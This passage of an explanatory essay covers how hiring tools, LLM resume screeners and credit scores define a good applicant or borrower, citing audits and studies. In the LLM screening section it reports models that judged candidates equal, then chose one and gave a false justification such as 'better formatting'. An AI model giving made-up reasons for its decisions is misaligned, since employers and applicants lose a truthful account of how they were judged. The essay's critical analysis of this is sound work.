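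Only five vendors gave any information about validation on their websites. Two said only that they had done it, one gave some description, and one presented a small case study. The fifth, Good&Co, published fairly rigorous studies of its personality measures, but nothing similar for the algorithm that recommended people for "culture fit". The other vendors may have done more than they disclosed, and all of them may have changed their practices since 2019.

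Vendors said more about bias. Seven discussed whether their assessments disadvantaged some groups or complied with the law. HireVue and pymetrics said that when they found such a disadvantage, they removed features closely related to the protected trait or gave them less weight. Like Evolv's decision, this changes the features but not the label. Another vendor, Knockri, claimed that its system was unbiased because there was "no benchmark of what the 'ideal candidate' looks like". But a tool needs some standard of what is better to score some applicants above others.

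Raghavan and colleagues are reluctant to blame the vendors. They think it is impossible to define an objective measure of a good employee, and they accept that ordinary hiring has many of the same faults. That is a fair defence of vendors who have to use an imperfect label, but it doesn't explain why so few vendors described how they had checked their labels.

HireVue, which scores video interviews, has reported substantial correlations, from 0.55 to 0.74, between its scores and those of trained evaluators. This means that the two sets of scores share about 30 to 55 per cent of their variance. If two evaluators' scores correlated at 0.65, about as well as supervisors' ratings do, and their errors were random, even a perfect model of their shared judgement could correlate at most √0.65, or about 0.81, with one evaluator's scores. A tool that reaches 0.74 would be close to that limit.

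If an employer already trusts trained evaluators, this is good evidence that the tool can do much of their work more cheaply, and some evidence that the scores aren't arbitrary. But it is weak evidence that applicants with high scores do the job well, because that link also depends on how well the evaluators judge job performance. The same limit applies to the program at St George's, which agreed even more closely with its assessors.

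Suppose the evaluators' scores correlate at 0.4 with later performance (an invented figure), and the tool's scores correlate at 0.74 with the evaluators'. If the errors in the two links are unrelated, as in the calculation for CarCorp's chain of proxies, the tool's scores will correlate at about 0.30 with performance. The correlation could be lower if the tool mainly learned parts of the evaluators' judgement that are unrelated to the job, such as a liking for confident speech. Given only the first two correlations, the tool's correlation with performance could be anywhere from −0.32 to 0.91.

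An employer can narrow this range by comparing the scores of the people it hires with how they later perform. To avoid selective labels, it would have to hire some people with low scores as well. It would also need to measure performance, and the obvious measures are supervisors' ratings, sales and time in the job.

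## What counts as a good applicant when a language model does the screening?

An employer can now screen applicants without any of these records by using a general language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to respond in words. The employer gives the model a job description, a CV and an instruction such as "score this candidate from 0 to 100", and the model returns a number, often with reasons. The standard for a good applicant comes from the job description, the prompt and whatever the model absorbed in training. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use such models without adapting them, although business secrecy makes reliable figures hard to find.

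Unlike St George's, which directly copied its panel's prejudices, an employer that screens with a language model doesn't directly copy those of its managers. But there are no labels to check the scores against, so researchers have had to invent applicants to test whether these models choose well.

### Pairs with a known better candidate

Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories from the recruitment platform Greenhouse, and used a language model to split each into required and preferred qualifications. A model then wrote a basic CV that met every requirement but included no extra qualifications. The researchers removed one to three requirements to make a weaker candidate, or added one to three preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. The better candidate in each pair therefore had every listed qualification the other had, plus at least one more. To make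 equally qualified pairs, they reworded a CV and added details that suggested race or sex, such as a name or an award from an association of Black professionals.

Nine models compared the pairs and could pick either candidate or decline to choose. The researchers defined criterion validity as the share of unequal pairs in which the model picked the better candidate, and discriminant validity as the share of equal pairs in which it declined. The criterion is the list of qualifications, not an outcome such as later job performance.

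The table averages results over CVs written by two models. The last column is approximate because it multiplies each model's error rate by the share of its errors in which the model picked the weaker candidate.

| Model | Correct, one qualification apart | Correct, three apart | Correct, all unequal pairs | Picked the weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 96% | 0.3% |
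| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 98.5% | 94% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 93% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 97.5% | 90% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.5% | 97% | 90% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 69.5% | 93% | 84% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.5% | 91.5% | 76% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 77% | 73% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 67% | 2.0% |

Most of the errors were refusals to choose. Llama 3.3 70B came last on correct choices, but it picked the weaker candidate far less often than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. An employer who has a recruiter look at the undecided pairs might reasonably prefer the 70B model despite its lower score.

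The models had more trouble with equally qualified candidates. Most declined to choose in fewer than 90 per cent of these pairs, and did worse when an award or a membership made race or sex explicit. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined in 99 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 95 per cent, but Gemma 3 12B in only 37 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B in 18 per cent. Some models described the candidates as equally qualified, then picked one and gave a false reason, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same. When forced to choose, the models tended to pick white men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference.

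A high score on equal pairs means little by itself, since a program that never chose anyone would get 100 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B chose neither applicant in 96 per cent of the equal software engineering pairs, but it also gave the wrong answer on more than half of the pairs with a single difference, nearly always by choosing neither.

Larger and newer models generally did better in this test, so the best models released since may well make fewer mistakes. But when the researchers used real, anonymised CVs from a Reddit forum, the share of correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points.

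### The job description as the definition of merit

The test assumes that only the qualifications in the job description matter. If an advertisement asks for a degree that nobody uses in the job, the candidate with the degree still counts as better, and a model that ignores the degree scores lower. Many advertisements also ask for soft skills such as "passion" and "curiosity". The models picked the better candidate in about 81 per cent of pairs that differed in soft skills, compared with 85 per cent for educational credentials. But a candidate counts as having more "passion" in this test when someone adds a line about it to the CV.

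The test also leaves out most of the choices that employers find difficult. Suppose a job lists ten qualifications and each applicant has each one with a probability of one half, independently of the others. The chance that one of two applicants has everything the other has and more is

2 × [(3/4)¹⁰ − (1/2)¹⁰] = 0.11

In nearly all of the remaining 89 per cent of pairs, each applicant has something the other lacks, so the list doesn't determine who is better. The dispute over whether to value speed or care arises only in such pairs. Castleman and colleagues accept that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a valid screening tool.

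### How the models weigh the list

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, built CVs in the same way for 14 jobs in India, in fields such as law, medicine and information technology. They made 15 versions of one CV for each job. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, each judged every version 20 times, giving 16,800 evaluations. The researchers also showed pairs of CVs to 15 experts in these fields, who agreed with the intended order 81 per cent of the time on average. So experts don't always agree that a candidate with strictly more of the listed qualifications is the better one.

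When Roy and colleagues prompted the models to check the qualifications one by one, all four reliably detected preferred qualifications that the researchers had added. They were much less reliable at detecting that a required one was missing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged 87 per cent of the missing requirements and MiniMax-M3 only 26 per cent. Perhaps the rest of the CV still suggested the missing skill, as a career in databases suggests a knowledge of SQL. But an employer that lists a requirement presumably wants to know when an applicant doesn't meet it.

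The form of the question also affected the result. For one software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the CV met three fewer requirements, yet the model recommended every version for the shortlist when asked for a yes or no. The cutoff score that best matched each model's yes-or-no answers ranged from 53 to 73, so a score of 60 corresponds to a yes from one model and a no from another. When comparing two CVs side by side, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first.

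Roy and colleagues then estimated how much each required qualification contributed to the score. In 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model, some requirements counted for significantly more than others. An employer might want unequal weights, but these came from the models.

### Using one model's verdicts to test another

Companies keep their verdicts on applicants confidential, which is a problem for researchers who want to study real applicants rather than invented ones. Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima (2026) faced this problem in *AutoScreen-FW*, which used 1,655 CVs from a Japanese job-hunting site. Japanese companies often hire graduates for their potential, which they judge from answers to open questions such as what the applicant was most committed to as a student. The researchers wanted to show that small models, which a company can run on its own computers, can judge these answers.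 In place of recruiters' verdicts, they used verdicts from three stronger models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and o3, which marked each CV as high or low quality.

The three judges disagreed on 39 per cent of the CVs. Because each verdict was yes or no, two of the three judges still agreed on each of those CVs, so a pair of judges agreed on 74 per cent of CVs on average (0.61 + 0.39/3). The choice of judge also changed which model scored higher. Qwen3-8B, a small model given a few examples to learn from, scored 87 per cent to GPT-5-mini's 84 when GPT-5.1 supplied the answers, but 67 per cent to GPT-5-mini's 69 when GPT-5.2 did.

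The researchers treat the three sets of verdicts as a stand-in for the way recruiters disagree, and admit that real recruiters may have different standards. They didn't ask any recruiters, so the disagreement between the models is weak evidence about them. The criteria came from career advice on how to write applications, such as putting the conclusion first and avoiding typing errors. An accuracy of 87 per cent therefore means that Qwen3-8B usually agreed with GPT-5.1 about whether an application followed this advice. Like CarCorp's, this is a chain of proxies, none of which measures how well anyone did a job. Zhao and Wei (2026) make a similar point in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 works on recruitment software. They write that better results in tests on companies' private records are evidence about the task in the test, and don't prove that a company hires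 better people.

### What earns marks beyond the list

Researchers can vary one detail of a CV at a time to find out what else affects a model's scores. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) combined 10,800 invented freelancers with 16 project briefs and had Gemini 2.0 Flash score all 172,800 pairs out of 10. Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points. Having no history on the freelance platform lowered it by 1.2 points, more than the 0.7 for having quite different technical skills, although the briefs didn't ask for any history.

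Gemini 2.0 Flash also marked candidates down for charging less than the client offered. One of its explanations was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience", even though every profile stated the freelancer's years of experience. Names that suggested a woman or an Arab man made almost no difference to the average score, but sex and ethnicity had more effect when the researchers asked the model to rank candidates side by side.

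Candidates' attitudes can also affect how a model screens them. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote the introductions of 566 CVs to express different views of AI but left the qualifications unchanged. Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose practical users of AI more often than candidates who stressed checking its output and keeping people in charge. The margin was 72 percentage points, or about 86 to 14 if there were no ties. It also chose candidates who didn't mention AI more often than the cautious ones, by 62 points. Mao and colleagues consider these attitudes irrelevant to merit, but an employer might value an accountant who checks what a machine produces. The effects were limited compared with those of real differences in qualifications, so they would matter most between similar candidates.

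The wording of a CV matters too. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs with identical work history, education and skills, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. The estimates were between 0.98 and 2.82 per cent higher for the male versions. Part of the gap came from adjectives. The researchers had described men with words like "technical" and women with words like "understanding", as people often do. In a smaller test with the same adjectives for both sexes, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in some of the models. Castleman and colleagues found the opposite bias, but their models chose between two candidates instead of estimating a salary, and most of the models were different.

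Some of these standards may be better than the ones recruiters use. *BiasLab* (2026) found that all ten models it tested leaned towards the view that people with employment gaps do the job as well as others. The study reports that no known research had established this. A parent returning to work might welcome the assumption, but an employer using one of these models may never learn that it has adopted it. By contrast, *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models still favour prestigious education in hiring even where training has reduced their demographic biases.

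*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) looked for such standards inside the models and identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to qualities such as adaptability and collaboration. Strengthening or weakening the patterns for those two qualities changed how likely a model was to hire a candidate.

### Applications written by the same model

Many applicants now use language models to write their CVs, and the employer's model may favour its own prose. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this on 2,245 CVs people wrote before such tools were common. Several models each wrote a new summary for every CV, then chose between it and the human one. After the researchers adjusted for length, tone and other signs of quality, the larger models favoured their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means the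 model picked its own summary 91 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B favoured their own summaries even where human readers thought the person's was better.

In a simulated competition for four interview places, applicants who used the employer's model to write their summaries were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. "Self-preference" may not be the right name for this effect, because GPT-4o picked DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 39 points before any adjustment for quality. That looks more like a bias toward a certain kind of machine-written prose. Telling the models to ignore who wrote the text reduced GPT-4o's bias against human summaries from 82 to 61 points and Llama's from 79 to 30.

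Those models judged a summary paragraph without the rest of the CV. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, used newer models and more of the application. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 real CVs in each of ten jobs, and nine of them also scored the applications from 1 to 10, for a total of 414,000 evaluations. When the evaluators could see the CV, the strongest self-preference was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost none. When they scored CVs alone, the stronger half of the candidates outscored the weaker half by 2.25 points, about ten times the strongest self-preference.

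A small advantage for some applicants can still keep others from getting interviews. In the worst combination, where the stronger candidates used a small free model and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, about two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because of the mismatch, in addition to roughly two who would have lost them anyway. The study included no letters written by people, so it doesn't show that the large disadvantage for human writers has gone away.

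Pagan and colleagues measured which features of a letter raised its score. When the models received only the letter, its similarity to the job advertisement counted for almost three times as much as the next feature, readability. The researchers had used the same kind of similarity, between the CV and the advertisement, to decide which half of the candidates was "stronger". Each model's own ranking put 86 to 94 per cent of the candidates in the same half, which the researchers take as evidence that the split reflects real quality. It could equally mean that the models rank candidates higher when their CVs read like the advertisement. No recruiter checked the candidates.

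### Is a written standard more open?

Screening with a prompt has real advantages over using labels made from past decisions or supervisors' ratings. A manager, an applicant or a judge can read the prompt, whereas nobody can read the reasons behind ten years of appraisal scores. If an employer finds that a requirement shuts out good people, it can delete the line and score everyone again the same afternoon, while a company with a trained model may have to collect new labels. Outsiders can also test the system with invented CVs, as these audits did.

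Having a written standard is less of a gain when the alternative is a recorded outcome. "Months in the job" is also a written standard, and it is more exact than "initiative". If a model predicts that someone will stay for 14 months and they leave after two, the prediction was wrong. Later events can't show that a score of 72 for initiative was wrong unless the employer first decides what the score should predict.

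The prompt also leaves out much of what decides the result, including the weights that Roy and colleagues found and the penalty for a low day rate. An employer that replaces GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 may change its standard without changing the prompt. The model's stated reasons don't reliably reveal the standard either, since some models cited formatting differences that didn't exist.

An employer could keep more control over the standard by asking the model only which qualifications each CV shows, then adding them up using weights the employer chose and published. Applicants could then dispute the weights. But the employer would first have to check how well the model reads CVs, since MiniMax-M3 overlooked about three in four of the missing requirements when Roy and colleagues gave it this task.

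## What does a credit score treat as a good borrower?

A lender can check whether its predictions came true, something an employer that scores CVs with a prompt often can't do. Each loan has a repayment schedule, and within a few years the accounts show whether the borrower followed it. Credit scores draw on millions of these records. But someone still had to decide how late a payment must be, and within what period, for the borrower to count as "bad".

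### From character to risk

In the early twentieth century, US lenders judged applicants by the "Four Cs": capital or collateral, capacity to pay, character, and conditions in the economy. Herrine's *Credit Reporting’s Vicious Cycles* describes how agents of the first consumer credit bureaus interviewed neighbours and bartenders, took notes on people's politics and sex lives, and repeated rumours they hadn't checked. Department stores interviewed applicants in person. Staff asked local shopkeepers about applicants' reputations and, according to Marron's *‘Lending by numbers’* (2007), noted who looked "shifty" or "flashy".

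In 1941 David Durand, working for the National Bureau of Economic Research, used statistics instead. He took a sample of old loans from banks and finance companies and looked for the combination of recorded attributes that best separated borrowers who had defaulted from the rest. The method came from a study that had used it to distinguish varieties of iris by their measurements. Bill Fair and Earl Isaac developed the first commercial scoring system in 1958, for a finance company in St. Louis. Lenders did not adopt scoring widely until the early 1970s, according to Fishelson-Holstine (2004) in *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations*. Marron reports that 82 per cent of banks used it by 1990.

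The change narrowed what lenders tried to find out. A bureau agent in 1920 wanted to know whether a person was honest, whereas Durand's method could only estimate how often people with similar attributes had failed to repay.

### Good, bad and indeterminate

To build a scorecard, analysts pick a date in the past and collect what a lender could have known about each person by then, from records covering a period called the observation window. They then look at what each person did during a fixed period after that date, called the outcome window or performance window. They have to keep the two windows separate because otherwise the model could "predict" a default from records that the default created.

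A rule then turns each person's history in the outcome window into a label. A 2010 Federal Reserve study, which copied the industry's methods, used credit records from June 2003 and December 2004. The researchers labelled people "bad" if they fell 90 or more days behind on an account during those 18 months. They labelled people "good" if they had paid at least one account on time and had never been late, apart from an isolated 30-day delay. Everyone else was "indeterminate", and most of this group had been 60 days late at worst. The researchers left this group out when they fitted the model, as is industry practice.

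Leaving out indeterminate borrowers makes the task look easier than it is. Suppose a lender has 850 good borrowers, 100 indeterminate ones and 50 bad ones. The lender trains the model on the 900 good and bad borrowers, of whom 5.6 per cent are bad. If half of the indeterminate borrowers eventually stop paying, 10 per cent of all 1,000 borrowers are bad. The lender will also use the model to score applicants of all three kinds, since nobody can tell in advance who will turn out to be indeterminate.

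The finished scorecard gives points for perhaps 8 to 12 attributes, which the analysts chose from hundreds. The lender then sets a cutoff. It might accept people whose odds of repaying are at least 20 to 1, so at the cutoff one borrower in 21 goes bad.

Ninety days is the usual threshold, but the rest of the definition varies. In research from 1996, the company Fair Isaac used a two-year outcome window and also counted people as bad if a lender had written off their debt, they had gone bankrupt or a court had ruled against them. A borrower who pays on time for 18 months, misses the next payments and is 90 days behind by month 22 is bad under Fair Isaac's definition but good under the one in the Federal Reserve study. A longer window catches more defaults like this one, but analysts have to wait longer for their labels and use data on earlier applicants, who may differ from today's.

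The amount overdue can matter as well as the number of days. *The Credit Scoring Problem*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the European Union's thresholds for consumer loans as €100 and 1 per cent of the amount owed. The 90-day count starts only once the arrears exceed both. So someone who overlooks an €80 bill for a year isn't in default, and neither is someone who is €1,500 behind on a €200,000 mortgage.

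Analysts must also decide whether to label loans or people. When a borrower stops paying a credit card but keeps paying the mortgage, the mortgage is in good standing if each loan has its own label, but in default if one label covers all the borrower's loans. EU guidelines allow separate labels only for certain consumer loans. The Federal Reserve researchers compared their own score with two commercial US scores that differed in a similar way. The TransRisk score predicted whether a person would fall seriously behind on at least one existing account within two years, while the VantageScore predicted whether this would happen on a randomly selected account, old or new. A person who defaults on one of ten accounts is bad by the TransRisk definition, but has only a one in ten chance of being bad by the VantageScore definition.

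### The same borrower on two loans

Barocas and Selbst argue that "creditworthy" came to mean able to meet the terms the credit industry had set up for issuing loans and collecting payments, usually a minimum amount every month. In their view, lenders defined creditworthiness through those terms rather than discovering it as an existing trait and learning to measure it. A farmer who earns everything at harvest might reliably repay a loan once a year and still be a bad borrower under a monthly schedule.

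The price of the loan makes a difference too. The monthly payment on a loan of P dollars over n months, at a monthly interest rate r, is

P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

The monthly payment on a $10,000 loan over 36 months is about $323 at an annual rate of 10 per cent and $398 at 25 per cent. A borrower with $350 a month to spare would pay in full every month at the lower rate, with $27 left over, but the same borrower would be nearly $48 short every month at the higher rate.

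Suppose the borrower with the dearer loan goes on paying $350, and the lender charges no late fees and counts each full instalment of arrears as 30 days. The arrears reach one instalment in month 9, two in month 17 and three in month 26. The label then depends on the threshold and the window:

| Threshold for "bad" | 12-month window | 24-month window | 36-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days late | Bad | Bad | Bad |
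| 60 days late | Not bad | Bad | Bad |
| 90 days late | Not bad | Not bad | Bad |

The Federal Reserve study's rule would classify this borrower as indeterminate and exclude them from the data, because they would be 60 days late at the end of the 18 months.

Lenders often charge riskier applicants more to make up for expected losses. Suppose a loan costs $323 a month at 10 per cent interest and $398 a month at 25 per cent. Of 100 applicants, 80 can afford either payment, 12 can afford only the lower one, and 8 can afford neither. If all of them borrow at 10 per cent, 8 will fall behind, and if they all borrow at 25 per cent, 20 will. A lender that expected a 20 per cent default rate and charged 25 per cent interest would see its prediction come true, partly because of the interest it charged.

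Herrine describes a vicious cycle in which an expensive loan makes default more likely, default lowers the borrower's score, and the lower score leads to another expensive loan. Herrine shows that this can happen even if credit reports contain no errors and scores predict default accurately, so correcting the reports would not stop it.

However, this part of Herrine's argument is a model and doesn't measure how many defaults high prices cause. Comparing default rates on cheap and expensive loans can't show this either, because lenders charge more to people they already consider risky. A lender could measure the effect by randomly offering different rates to applicants with similar scores.

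Rice and Swesnik (2013), in *Discriminatory Effects of Credit Scoring*, describe how segregation in the United States kept people of colour away from mainstream lenders and left them with fringe lenders that charged much more. If higher prices do cause many defaults, these borrowers' repayment records would look worse than those of white borrowers with the same income and habits, which would be label bias even if every missed payment in the file really happened.

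The state of the economy also affects who defaults. Miller's lecture slides, *Machine Learning at the Credit Bureau* (2025), show how a bureau can calculate a person's score for both normal conditions and a downturn. The difference between the two is a "sensitivity" score, which depends on factors such as how many of the person's accounts are past due. Two people with the same ordinary score can therefore have quite different chances of repaying if a recession begins.

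A lender can partly solve the problem by adding the monthly payment to the model's inputs. The model could then rate the borrower with $350 to spare as low risk on one loan and high risk on the other. A general score from a credit bureau can't do this, because the same score is used for every loan the person might apply for. Fishelson-Holstine, who was head of research and development at Fair Isaac, says that its FICO score is not tied to any particular level of risk. The score ranks a lender's applicants, and the odds of repayment at a score of, say, 680 vary from lender to lender and over time.

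### Default or profit?

If the "bad" borrower, who has the more expensive loan, pays $350 a month for all 36 months, the lender collects $12,600. That is almost $1,000 more than the roughly $11,616 it would collect from the borrower who repays the cheaper loan in full. Even if the lender never recovers the arrears, it earns about 16 per cent a year on the more expensive loan.

Credit cards widen the gap between a reliable customer and a profitable one. In an invented example, one customer owes $3,000 throughout the year at 20 per cent interest and is just over 30 days late three times, with a $30 fee each time. The other spends $500 a month and always clears the balance.

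| | Carries a balance, pays late | Clears the balance monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | $600 | $0 |
| Late fees | $90 | $0 |
| Fees from shops (1.5%) | – | $90 |
| Income for the lender | $690 | $90 |
| Label by days past due | Indeterminate | Good |

Before the lender's own costs, the late payer is worth more than seven times as much. Even if a default would cost the lender the whole $3,000 and the year's income, the late payer would still be the better customer unless the chance of default was above about 16 per cent.

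Marron reports that people in the US card industry came to call customers who clear their balance every month "deadbeats", a word that normally means someone who doesn't pay their debts. In the 1980s, lenders began to use profit scoring, which treats default risk as one of several things that affect what a customer is worth. The card company Providian looked for people who cared more about a low minimum payment than a high interest rate, and who would build up debt but rarely default. "We found the best of the bad," a former executive said. Providian became the fifth largest card provider in the United States, but it was also accused of predatory lending and illegal debt collection, and paid $300 million in settlements.

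Commercial lenders ultimately want profit, so it has an obvious advantage over default as a business target. But profit is a worse measure of creditworthiness because it depends even more than default does on the lender's own fees. For example, the profit from a borrower who always pays 40 days late depends partly on the lender's late fees.

### An audit of an online lender

Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (December 2025) used both kinds of outcome in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* to audit a large US fintech platform, which makes loans online with no human underwriter. They had the repayment histories of 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 and all the inputs to the lender's risk model. Because the law bars such lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex, the platform had estimated race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names.

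Comparing default rates between groups does not show whether a lender treated them differently. Suppose a lender estimates every applicant's risk of default perfectly and accepts anyone below 10 per cent. If the accepted applicants have an average risk of 2 per cent in one group and 8 per cent in another, the second group will default about four times as often, even though the lender used the same rule for everyone.

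The researchers compared returns instead. Suppose a lender wants to earn 8 per cent on a one-year loan, and a borrower who defaults pays nothing. If the risk of default is 8 per cent, the lender has to charge 17.4 per cent interest (1.08/0.92 − 1). A lender that mistakes the risk for 5 per cent will charge only 13.7 per cent and earn 4.6 per cent on average. So if one group's loans earn less than another's, the lender has probably undercharged that group for its risk.

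The platform's annual returns were as follows:

| Borrowers | Annual return |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | Between 8.3% and 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

Black borrowers and men also defaulted more often than other groups. The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, so it should have earned more from these two groups, not less. Among people who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

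The lender did not share its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs. That model underestimated the risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. When they added race and sex to the inputs, the estimates were accurate for every group. The change hardly affected how well the model ranked people. When comparing a borrower who defaulted with one who didn't, the first model gave the defaulter the higher risk 66.5 per cent of the time, and the second did so 66.7 per cent of the time. A developer who looked only at this figure would have had no sign of the errors for either group.

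With the second model, the approval rate for Black applicants would fall by 3 percentage points and their average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points. Approvals for women would rise by 1.5 points. US law forbids lenders from using such a model, and the researchers present these numbers only as an illustration.

They also considered whether Black borrowers and men might be better at shopping around. Using 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, they estimated what the lender would have earned if everyone it approved had taken the first offer, and found much the same gaps.

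The audit is good evidence that this lender charged women too much for their risk and Black borrowers too little. It is less certain that Black borrowers "benefited", as the researchers put it. A cheap loan helps a borrower who repays it, but a default damages the borrower's credit record. The audit also compares returns only on loans that people received, so it would not detect a lender that turned away Black applicants at random and gave fair terms to the rest.

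### Scores that work better for some groups

Coots and colleagues found risk estimates that were wrong on average for some groups. The 2010 Federal Reserve study tested instead whether credit scores used inputs as stand-ins for race, sex or age. The researchers built a scorecard from the records of 301,536 people, with 312 possible inputs. They then refitted it in ways that removed the influence of race, for example by using only white people's records. An input that predicted default only because it revealed a person's race would have lost its weight in the new scorecard.

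The average score of each racial group moved by less than 0.2 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and the results for sex were similar. The results for age were different because the average age of a person's accounts partly stood in for the person's own age, which made older people's scores too low and younger people's too high.

This result was important at the time, but the data are more than twenty years old and the question was narrow. Large differences between the scores of racial groups remained. The study also did not question the 90-day label. If expensive loans had pushed more Black borrowers into default, a scorecard fitted only to white borrowers could have had the same weights, and the study would still have found no problem.

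The study doesn't contradict the 2025 audit either. Suppose late payments raise the risk of default by the same amount in two groups, but the second group's risk is 2 points higher at any given number of late payments, perhaps because its members have fewer relatives who could lend them money. A model without data on group membership will weigh late payments correctly and still underestimate the second group's risk.

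A score can also be right on average for a group but less informative about its members. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million Americans to property and marketing records and checked how well mortgage applicants' VantageScores predicted later defaults. The scores did 7 per cent worse for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent worse for low-income applicants, on the usual measure of how well a score ranks people.

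Noise in a credit score can harm people even though the errors cancel out. In an invented example, five applicants each have a 2 per cent risk of default, five have an 18 per cent risk, and the lender accepts anyone below 8 per cent. If the score separates the two groups, the five safe applicants get loans. If their files contain too little information, all ten get the average score of 10 per cent and the lender refuses them all. With a cutoff of 12 per cent, the lender would accept all ten, and the lack of information would help the five risky applicants. Noise therefore does the most damage to safe borrowers in groups that lenders consider risky on average.

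Blattner and Nelson tried to close the gap by fitting a separate model for each group and by giving minority borrowers more weight, but neither made much difference. About half of the gap came from differences in the credit files. Minority borrowers' files were more likely to cover only a few loans or a short period, or to contain past defaults. The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no defaults on file. One explanation they suggest is that creditors report defaults differently for different groups, in which case some of the labels would be wrong too.

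They estimate that if scores were equally precise for everyone, the gap in approval rates between minority and other mortgage applicants could shrink by up to half. This estimate depends on a model of how lenders decide. The extra information needed to make scores more precise is hard to get, because people build up a credit file mostly by borrowing. Someone who is refused a loan therefore has a thinner file at the next application than if they had been approved.

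### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

A lender has no repayment records for applicants it rejected, which is called the selective labels problem. Credit analysts try to correct for this with reject inference, estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved and adding those estimates to the training data.

Suppose 200 applicants have similar scores. The lender accepted 120, of whom 12 defaulted, and refused the other 80. The simplest method is to assume that the refused applicants would have defaulted at the same rate of 10 per cent, and label 8 of them as bad. But the loan officer may have refused them for good reasons that aren't in the data. An analyst who thinks they were twice as risky will label 16 as bad, which raises the estimated default rate for all 200 from 10 to 14 per cent. Nothing in the lender's files shows which assumption is right, but the model treats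 these guesses in the same way as the recorded defaults.

Records of other debts can help lenders estimate whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson checked whether people whose mortgage applications had failed went on to default on other debts, such as a car loan. Among people who did get a mortgage, defaults on other loans predicted mortgage defaults well. This method leaves out people who couldn't borrow anywhere. It can also mislead when the other loan was more expensive. If a bank refuses the borrower with $350 to spare a loan at 10 per cent, and the borrower takes one at 25 per cent and falls behind, the bank will conclude that it was right to refuse, even if the borrower could have repaid at 10 per cent.

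Blattner and Nelson also used the inspections that check whether US banks are meeting the credit needs of their local communities. Banks tend to lend more just before an inspection, so they accept some people they would have refused a few months earlier. Their repayment records are direct evidence about applicants just below the usual cutoff, but not about those far below it. To learn about those applicants too, a lender would have to approve a few of them at random and accept the losses.

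### Medical bills, rent and instalment purchases

Recent disputes in the United States have concerned which debts should appear in a credit report. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to remove medical debts from the reports lenders use, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in July. That month, the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac announced that they would accept loans scored with VantageScore 4.0, which can include rent payments. Fair Isaac had announced in June that it would offer scores that include "buy now, pay later" loans, which split the price of a purchase into a few instalments.

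Such changes can affect the inputs, the label or both, with different effects. If an unpaid hospital bill is an input, the model gives it little weight unless people with such bills default more often on their loans. If the bill counts towards the label, someone who gets ill and can't pay it is a bad borrower by definition. Fair Isaac's 1996 definition had this effect in some cases, because it counted court judgments and a hospital could sue over an unpaid bill.

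Including rent payments in a credit score can help people who have never borrowed. About 17 per cent of the people in the Federal Reserve's sample had no TransRisk score, generally because they had too few active accounts. If rent were an input, a tenant who has paid on time for ten years could get a good score. But if missed rent also counted as a bad outcome, a tenant who withheld rent in a dispute over repairs would get the same label as one who couldn't pay.

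Instalment purchases don't fit the usual definitions well. A loan with four payments over six weeks is due to end before anyone could be 90 days late on it. Someone who takes out twelve of these loans a year could miss a payment on any of them, so it matters a great deal whether the analyst labels each loan or the person.

### How far a record of default reaches

Lenders can fairly reply that default is a recorded event, wherever they set the threshold, and that they have good reason to predict it. Missed payments cost them money, and if they ignored the risk, they would have to charge other customers more. A hospital that rates nurses by patients seen per shift has a weaker case for its label, because seeing many patients may not be what it wants from a nurse.

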